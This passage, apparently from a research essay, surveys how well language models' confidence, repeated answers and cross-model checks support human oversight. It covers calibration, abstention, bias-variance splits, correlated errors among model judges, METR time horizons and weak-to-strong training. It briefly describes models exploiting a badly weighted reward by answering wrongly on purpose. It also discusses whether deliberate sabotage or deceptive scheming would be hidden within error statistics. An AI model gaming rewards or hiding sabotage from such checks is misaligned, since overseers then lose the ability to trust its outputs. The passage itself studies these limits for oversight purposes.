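The public rarely uses base models. Developers train them further to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and reason step by step, and each kind of training can damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The version trained on example answers was better calibrated than the version trained further on comparisons between better and worse answers, and the latter was significantly miscalibrated.

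Step-by-step reasoning caused a different problem by making base models underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 replies. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning could break calibration, because a model cannot predict its answer before it has worked through the problem.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of instruction training on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) on a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.06 before the training to 0.22 afterwards in the usual chat format. The training made the models more accurate, but it raised their confidence by much more.

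The chat format affects a model's confidence partly through who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed the same answer to the model instead of the user, the model's confidence in it was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how they asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, although some remains.

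Reinforcement learning often gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, which doesn't reward it for reporting doubt. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3 models that were already overconfident. On a test of common sense, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% but reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.168 to 0.148. Training on labelled answers instead reduced the ECE to 0.060, with an accuracy of 81.3%. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the models had usually settled on an answer in their written reasoning, so the probability of the final answer carried almost no information about doubt.

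#### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for how well its stated confidence matches its results. Finlay and colleagues' CALIBER method asks the model for its confidence before and after it reasons. Training compares the first estimate with the share of attempts at that question that succeed, and the second with whether that attempt was correct. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.162 for a version rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.7% compared with 83.3%.

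*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. One of them gives 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² for a right answer at confidence *c*, and −2*c*² for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries, and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is −0.12. If it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong, at zero confidence, it gets 0. Changing the coefficient 2 to 1 in both formulas raises the expected reward for trying to 0.09, which makes trying the better choice.

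Models learned to exploit the badly weighted reward. On hard questions from a reading test with some of the source passages removed, a small Qwen model scored 21% when rewarded only for correct answers and 10% under the badly weighted reward. On difficult mathematics problems, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewards that satisfied Tan and colleagues' conditions mostly avoided this loss. Their experiments used only small models, but larger models would have the same incentive.

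These results make it hard to blame miscalibration on a lack of capability. Base models are often calibrated at every size, but common kinds of further training make them overconfident. A better reward can restore much of the lost calibration, at least on the kind of question used in training.

### Declining to answer

Good confidence estimates let a model choose which questions to answer. If the ideal predictor in the 80/20 task declines to answer the ambiguous 20% of cases, its coverage, the share of cases it answers, falls to 80%, and its error rate falls from 6.8% on all cases to 1% on the cases it answers. This is consistent with the error floor, which assumes the predictor must answer every case.

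OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a well-known comparison of two older models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone, but it made nearly three times as many mistakes. Even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right when it answered (last row). It still declined too few questions for almost any practical use.

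Most tests reward guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than a missing one. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is three points at a threshold of 75%. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

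Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties like these. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough. When a mistake lost three or nine points, all four had negative scores on SimpleQA and would have done better by never answering.

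Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. On the ordinary test, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per mistake, the remedy raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

#### Models in late 2026

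The best models of December 2026 know much more, but some still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

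Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are far more cautious. On the questions they did not get right, they gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time, so each was wrong on at most about 4% of the whole test. But neither had one of the three highest net scores, so each got no more than about two-thirds of the questions right. If one of them got 60% right, it would have been wrong on about 1.6%, and it would be a better choice than Fable 5.2 wherever a mistake does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

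A model can have a low rate of wrong guesses without knowing much. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

The most accurate models have improved in both respects. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy on an earlier set of Artificial Analysis's questions, with 57% right and a net score of 20, so it answered about 37% wrong. Later in the year, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first, with 67% right and about 24% wrong. The share of missed questions on which the leading model gave a wrong answer fell from about 86% to 73%. These figures can't be compared with those for Fable 5.2, because Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions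 that had become too easy.

### What an overseer can do with a model's confidence

The main benefit is knowing which cases to check. Suppose an overseer of the 80/20 task has time to order the second test for one case in five. Using the ideal predictor's confidence, the overseer would choose the ambiguous fifth, which contains 6.0 of the 6.8 mistakes in every hundred cases. With the constant predictor, the overseer would have to choose at random and would reach only about 1.4 of them. Yaldiz and colleagues similarly suggest calling in a larger model or a person when confidence is low.

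An overseer can't use a model's confidence alone to tell what kind of help the model needs. A model may be 70% confident because the outcome is partly random, because it has never seen the relevant fact, or because it has not thought for long enough. Letting the model search or think for longer will sometimes reveal the cause, but if neither helps, the overseer still can't conclude that the model has reached an error floor.

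All the measures of calibration in this section also require someone to mark the answers. When nobody can, the overseer has to hope that the model is as well calibrated on those questions as on the ones people can check. Finlay and colleagues' results give only limited support for this. They trained their 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, where its ECE was 0.022. Its ECE was 0.025 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.111 on trivia and 0.399 on SimpleQA, where it answered only 5% of questions correctly. Without marked answers, an overseer would not have known that the model's confidence was reliable on the science questions but far too high on SimpleQA.

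Nakkiran and colleagues offer a partial way to predict a model's calibration without an answer key. They trained a small add-on to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where this distribution was easy to learn, the model tended to be well calibrated. But the theory covers base models on familiar kinds of questions, and it gives no guarantee for models after reinforcement learning, which people most need to oversee.

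Using the overseer's own verdicts as the marks would not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues warn that marking errors can affect the confidence a model learns to state. In the earlier example with 5% of the answer key wrong, the 99% accurate model matched the key 94.1% of the time. If it could not tell which questions had a wrong key, training would teach it to state 94.1% confidence, which is too low for its true accuracy. Marking errors can also make a model overconfident, which is more dangerous. If experts all make the same mistake on some type of question, a model could learn to give their wrong answer with 99% confidence and still appear almost perfectly calibrated when they mark it.

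## Errors that change from attempt to attempt and errors that repeat

An overseer without an answer key can also ask a model the same question several times. If the question has one right answer and the replies differ, at least one must be wrong. If they all match, the model may be right, or it may be making the same mistake every time.

A language model's replies to the same question differ because, at each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software usually draws one at random. An unlucky draw early on can make the rest of the answer wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, points out that repeating a multiple-choice question therefore gives a spread of answers. Bradley found patterns in the wrong answers, some of them common to several models, although we might expect a poorly performing model to spread its choices evenly over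 the options.

This randomness comes from the model, so repetition can remove it. Suppose a model wrongly calls 221 (13 × 17) a prime number in 20% of attempts. The majority of eleven independent attempts will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if the question is how a fair coin will land, the majority of eleven predictions will still be wrong half the time, because the randomness comes from the coin.

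Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model called 221 prime in 60% of attempts, a majority vote over eleven attempts would be wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family to separate bias from variance, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer in nearly every attempt.

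The simplest version of their method uses squared error. If a model fails a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on KL divergence, which gave similar results. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

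This share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors varied more among the longer attempts, even though these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and error rates fell fastest on the hardest questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, so larger models moved in the right direction on average but still made inconsistent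 errors along the way.

#### What happens when the key is wrong

Because Hägele and colleagues assume zero noise, they have to count every disagreement with the answer key as bias or variance. A model that consistently gives the true answer to a miskeyed question therefore counts as biased.

This could distort the results a lot. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 98% of attempts and errs at random in the other 2%, so all of its real error is variance. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, the model's measured error is about 6.8%. Of that, 4.9 points come from consistently giving the true answer where the key is wrong, so about 70% of the measured error would look like bias.

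Faulty answer keys may partly explain the trend on easy questions. As a model's real mistakes disappear, its disagreements with a faulty key make up more of its measured error, and these repeat from attempt to attempt. Wrong keys can't easily explain the opposite trend on the hardest questions, since they would tend to hide it. If a question is ambiguous and the model picks one of two reasonable readings at random each time, the method counts the result as variance, but no number of attempts would show which reading the questioner meant.

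### What the split can show about goals

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics disputed this soon after the paper appeared. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error would count as "incoherent", but the post argues that the model could still coherently pursue harmful goals. It also objects that the paper effectively assumes models will not scheme deceptively.

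Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would put us in a much better position, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

The critic's example is stronger than it looks. If the smaller number is the squared bias, the values are almost exactly those of a model that fails once in a thousand attempts. When a model fails with probability *p*, the variance share is 1 − *p*, so a model that fails rarely on every task has nearly all its squared error in the variance term. Sohl-Dickstein is right that low bias is good to have, because a majority vote can then remove most of the errors, but the formula gives the same split whether the failure is a typing slip or deliberate sabotage.

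*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, and focuses on how they group questions by reasoning length. The comparison between attempts at the same question partly answers this, but a model may also reason for longer on one attempt because it has already run into trouble. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be a sign of variable errors, but there is little evidence that it causes them.

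### What averaging can remove

Suppose *k* estimates each have the same variance, and every pair has correlation *r*. Averaging them leaves this share of the original variance:

$$r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

Averaging repeated estimates reduces the variance but leaves all of the bias. The average of nine uncorrelated estimates has one-ninth the variance of a single estimate. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.25, one-third of the variance remains, and even averaging an unlimited number of estimates would leave a quarter.

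One model's attempts at the same question are usually independent draws, so *r* is zero and any error they share is bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each of the graduate-level science questions. When they averaged groups of *k* answers, with *k* up to 32, the variance fell as 1/*k* and the bias did not change.

An overseer can't find the mistakes that a model repeats just by sampling the same model more times. *Uncovering Confident Failures* compares answers from a small group of language models of similar size. Adding the disagreement between models to the disagreement within each model better predicted which answers were correct, and exposed some confident mistakes that repeated sampling had missed. This method can't expose a mistake that all the models make.

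Majority votes have the same limit. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always make the same mistakes. Now suppose all five are wrong together on 10% of questions and err independently on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right 89% of the time, and adding more judges of this kind could not raise it above 90%.

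Any two of these judges have an error correlation of 0.44. The errors of real models may be about as correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models used as judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. By the averaging formula, nine judges are worth two independent ones when their error correlation is about 0.44.

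### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using 349 models on one set of benchmarks and 71 on another. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Some apparently unrelated models also made unexpectedly similar errors, and more accurate models agreed with each other more often.

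*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity rose strongly with capability, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Wrong answer keys could explain some of the rise in shared mistakes as models improve, because two models that both give the true answer to a miskeyed question appear to share a mistake. Suppose a test has four options per question and 5% of its key is wrong, and two models make independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. When the key marks both models wrong, they will agree 35% of the time if each gives the true answer to half of the questions, and 55% of the time if each gives it to 80%. Agreement rises by 20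 points even though the models share no more real mistakes than chance would produce. The evidence that models share mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so more as they improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models would reduce the variance of their errors by only 15%. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, two forecasters who both gave the best possible probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same unpredictable events would surprise both. The correlation would then reflect some irreducible uncertainty as well as shared misjudgement. The comparison with people is more informative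 than the raw number, as long as the paper measured both the same way.

#### Why correlation matters more when errors are rare

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, by asking them to judge true and false claims. They looked for cases where two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate at which both do so is

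$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Pairing models from different families, which many developers hope will avoid shared errors, helped less than one might expect. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average error correlation was 0.26 between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a second model.

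That conclusion may not hold for much more accurate models. In their data, correlation accounted for about half of the shared errors. If it stayed at 0.3 while error rates fell, it would soon account for nearly all of them:

| Error rate of each model | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong at a correlation of 0.3 | Share due to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 85% |
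| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 99.7% |

In the last row, independent errors would coincide once in a million cases, while the correlated errors coincide about once in 3,300. The second model misses at least 30% of the first model's errors, however rare errors become.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models accept both, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.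 A model trained to avoid contradicting itself could pass the check and still make many shared errors.

### Long tasks

An error rate that is negligible for one answer can be serious over a long task. If each step has a probability *ε* of a fatal error, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, a model has about a 99% chance of completing 10 steps, 80% for 223 steps, 50% for 693 steps, and 37% for 1,000 steps.

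This calculation assumes that every error is fatal, whereas people and AI agents often notice a mistake and fix it. If the model makes an error in 0.1% of steps, its chance of completing 1,000 steps depends heavily on the share it repairs:

| Share of errors repaired | Fatal errors per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 37% |
| 70% | 0.03% | 74% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90% |
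| 99% | 0.001% | 99% |

A checker whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the model's would eliminate about 70% of the model's errors if it repaired every error it caught and introduced none. Voting at every step could do better or worse than the checker, depending on how often errors repeat. With three independent attempts per step, majority voting would complete the task 99.7% of the time. If a tenth of the errors occurred in every attempt, voting would succeed only about 90% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts per step.

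Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Voting is also often impractical in the real world because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. It is more practical for tasks like writing a function, where a program can generate ten versions and keep the best.

### Task length at different levels of reliability

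The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would take to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

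If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, doubling the horizon would require halving that rate. A floor on the rate would therefore limit the horizon to about 0.69 divided by the lowest possible rate. METR's trend shows no sign of such a limit so far. But METR chooses well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success, so a floor caused by missing information or vague instructions would be hard to see in its results.

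Much less is known about higher reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, a model from 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, so GPT-5's success rate at first fell faster than a constant rate predicts as tasks got longer.

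Differences between tasks explain this better than random slips at every step do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again could help with the mixed third. To succeed at the tasks it always failed, GPT-5 would need a new ability or different information, unless the tasks themselves were broken.

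METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Extending the curve implied by GPT-5's two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, whereas a constant error rate would give two minutes. Neither estimate is reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way.

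METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. The growth rate is also more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

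AI seems to be much less reliable at work inside AI companies than these benchmarks suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a success rate of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons projected from benchmarks. The ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete.

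Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the horizons measured at high reliability. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate but 10% of tasks of every length are impossible, the 50% horizon would be about 15% shorter than without the impossible tasks, and the 80% horizon would be 47% shorter. There would be no 99% horizon, because even a perfect agent would succeed only 90% of the time.

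## Training a capable model on fallible human judgement

Some of the mistakes that a model repeats in every attempt come from the people who trained it. Developers often train language models on human judgements, such as which of two answers is better, and people sometimes judge wrongly. The trained model, or student, can have an error rate far below, equal to or above that of its labels, depending on which questions the judges get wrong and how consistently.

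### Random mistakes cancel out

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and *p(x)* is the true probability that the answer to question *x* is yes. If a judge flips each label at random with probability *ρ*, the probability of a "yes" label becomes (1 − *ρ*)*p(x)* + *ρ*(1 − *p(x)*). Calling this *p̃(x)* and subtracting one half gives

$$\tilde p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\rho)\left(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

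When *ρ* is below one half, 1 − 2*ρ* is positive, so the two sides have the same sign. The more likely answer is then also the more likely label, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. If every question has one certain answer and the judge flips 20% of the labels, a perfect student will answer every question correctly but match only 80% of its labels.

This derivation assumes unlimited data. With 40% flips, only 60% of labels are right, and a student with few examples may memorise the wrong ones. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, trained ordinary dense networks on small datasets with 40% random label noise. The networks' accuracy on the training labels increasingly exceeded their accuracy on new data. Adding a bottleneck to limit memorisation improved accuracy on 93% of 30 datasets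 at this noise level, but gave no reliable benefit with clean labels. At least some of the damage was therefore excess error, since a different network could avoid it with the same labels.

### Consistent mistakes survive

Suppose the judges are always wrong on a recognisable 10% of questions, such as proofs that use one subtle but invalid step, and always right on the rest. A student that learns to reproduce their labels exactly will also be wrong on that 10%. More data or capacity only makes the student match the judges more closely. If the same judges mark a test, the student will get a perfect score despite its errors.

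Real judges are usually somewhere in between. Let *q(x)* be the probability that a judge mislabels question *x*. The labels' error rate is the average of *q(x)*. A perfect student gives each question its more common label, so it errs only where *q(x)* is above one half.

| How judges err | Wrong labels | Student's agreement with labels | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every question | 20% | 80% | 0% |
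| Always, on a tenth of questions | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 40% of the time, on a fifth of questions | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| 60% of the time, on a fifth of questions | 12% | 92% | 20% |

The students in the bottom two rows agree with their labels equally often, yet one is always right and the other errs more often than its judges. (A perfect student's error rate can be at most twice that of its labels, because at least half the labels are wrong wherever the student is.)

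Whether a labelling mistake is random also depends on the student model. Suppose human judges sometimes accept proofs that contain a particular invalid step. A weak student that can't recognise the step sees a few wrong labels scattered among similar proofs, and the more numerous correct labels outweigh them in training. A stronger student may learn exactly when the judges accept the step, and copy their mistakes.

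### How often human raters agree

In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These comparisons rarely have an answer key, so researchers usually report how often the raters agree.

In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a benchmark whose raters, a small group of PhD students, had explicit written criteria. The raters still could not reach a consensus on 15% of the samples, which were discarded. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

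Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If everyone had a fixed preference and accidentally reported the opposite 20% of the time, two reports would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The result fits the example of 20% random flips, though the sample is small and some people may have changed their minds.

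#### Slips, shared mistakes and differences of value

An agreement rate of 80% has several possible explanations. Every rater might slip at random about 11% of the time. Or the raters might never slip but have lasting differences of value that split them evenly on 40% of the questions. Shared mistakes could be common in either case, because raters who make the same mistake agree.

The favourable case applies only to random slips. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a perfect student will always write short answers. More labels will not make it satisfy the other 40%, but information about who is asking might. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effects of the question, the rater and the setting on each label, and offers a way to assess whether a task is more likely to have one truth for everyone or a separate one for each person.

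Treating differences in values as noise can also damage the reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn superficial cues such as text formatting.

Shared mistakes are harder to find, because neither repeating the question nor adding raters exposes them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive tone skewed raters' judgements of how many factual errors an answer contained. A model can easily recognise and produce an assertive tone, and Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately assertive.

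Averaging can't remove shared mistakes from human labels, just as it can't remove them from models' answers. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) shows that even with unlimited raters, their average bias remains, along with any variation they share. Discarding contested comparisons, as the makers of Omni-Reward did, doesn't help either, because it keeps every mistake that the raters all make.

Language models used as raters agree with one another more often than people do. In *TaP*, they agree on over 90% of the comparisons. This could mean that they make fewer careless mistakes, but models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their labels are right.

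### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can yet measure directly how a superhuman model would learn from human labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues replaced the human judge with a small language model. They trained this weak teacher on true labels and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to show what it could achieve. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

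$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{larger model trained on true labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of zero.

They used base models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation differed by a factor of up to ten million. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers and more than 40% when the two models were closer in ability. When predicting human preferences for ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10%.

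In further experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the teacher's error rate the same but changed which labels were wrong. Students recovered well from random flips but overfitted quickly when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's opinion to the text of every question, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence term from about 0.8 to 0.046.

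Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging and the opposite of what the example of the invalid proof step might suggest. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people oversee superhuman models. The students in their experiments may never have learned to predict a small model's quirks, while a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting people.

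### When the student improves on its teacher

Burns and colleagues point out that, with infinite data, a student model trained simply to fit its teacher's labels should learn to imitate the teacher perfectly. Their students improved on their teachers partly because training stopped before that point. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data.

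Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out this effect for a simple kind of network. The teacher is too small to represent the true function, and the student is extremely wide. The student first learns the main pattern, which the teacher has mostly right, and picks up the teacher's errors later. On a scale where always predicting zero gives a squared error of 1, the student's error can never be lower than the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 therefore can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. For some target functions, stopping at the right time gets close to this limit. With no early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher. (These results rely on an approximation that matched their simulations closely.)

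The right time to stop training is hard to find without true labels. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR on language questions by 10 points when they chose the stopping point using true labels instead of the teacher's labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same rise and fall in their analysis of image-style networks with plenty of data.

A student can also avoid copying its teacher without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a student with the same capacity as its teacher that trains until it fits every label, but can still outperform the teacher because it has too few examples to reconstruct it exactly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) find that improvement is more likely when the student approximates its teacher's average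 prediction, which removes errors that vary but leaves any bias in the average.

Consistent errors are harder to correct. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that rely partly on a misleading cue, such as the pasture behind a cow. In its theory, if cases where the cue fails are equally common in the teacher's and student's training data, the student always outperforms the teacher given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to do so even with unlimited labels. In the experiments, retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident consistently helped.

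#### Filtering the teacher's labels

A developer can also try to remove the wrong labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether each of its answers was right, and kept only the answers the network scored highest. On general-knowledge questions, student models trained on these labels performed better than students trained on true answers in one of eight settings, and the difference was not statistically significant in five others.

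Their results also show how PGR can mislead. One teacher scored 43.1%, and its student, a 13-billion-parameter model, scored 73.8% before any training:

| Training for the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Unfiltered labels from the teacher | 74.7% |
| Filtered labels from the teacher | 80.9% |
| True answers | 81.2% |

By the 2023 formula, training on the unfiltered labels gives the student a PGR of 0.83, but it would have had 0.81 without training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student's score. On that measure, training on the unfiltered labels achieved only 12% of the gain from training on true answers, while training on the filtered labels achieved 96%.

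The filter has to be trained on similar questions whose true answers are known. It worked when trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and used on another, but did worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. For a superhuman model, people would have to train the filter on questions they can answer and hope it works on those they can't.

#### Researchers with access to the true labels

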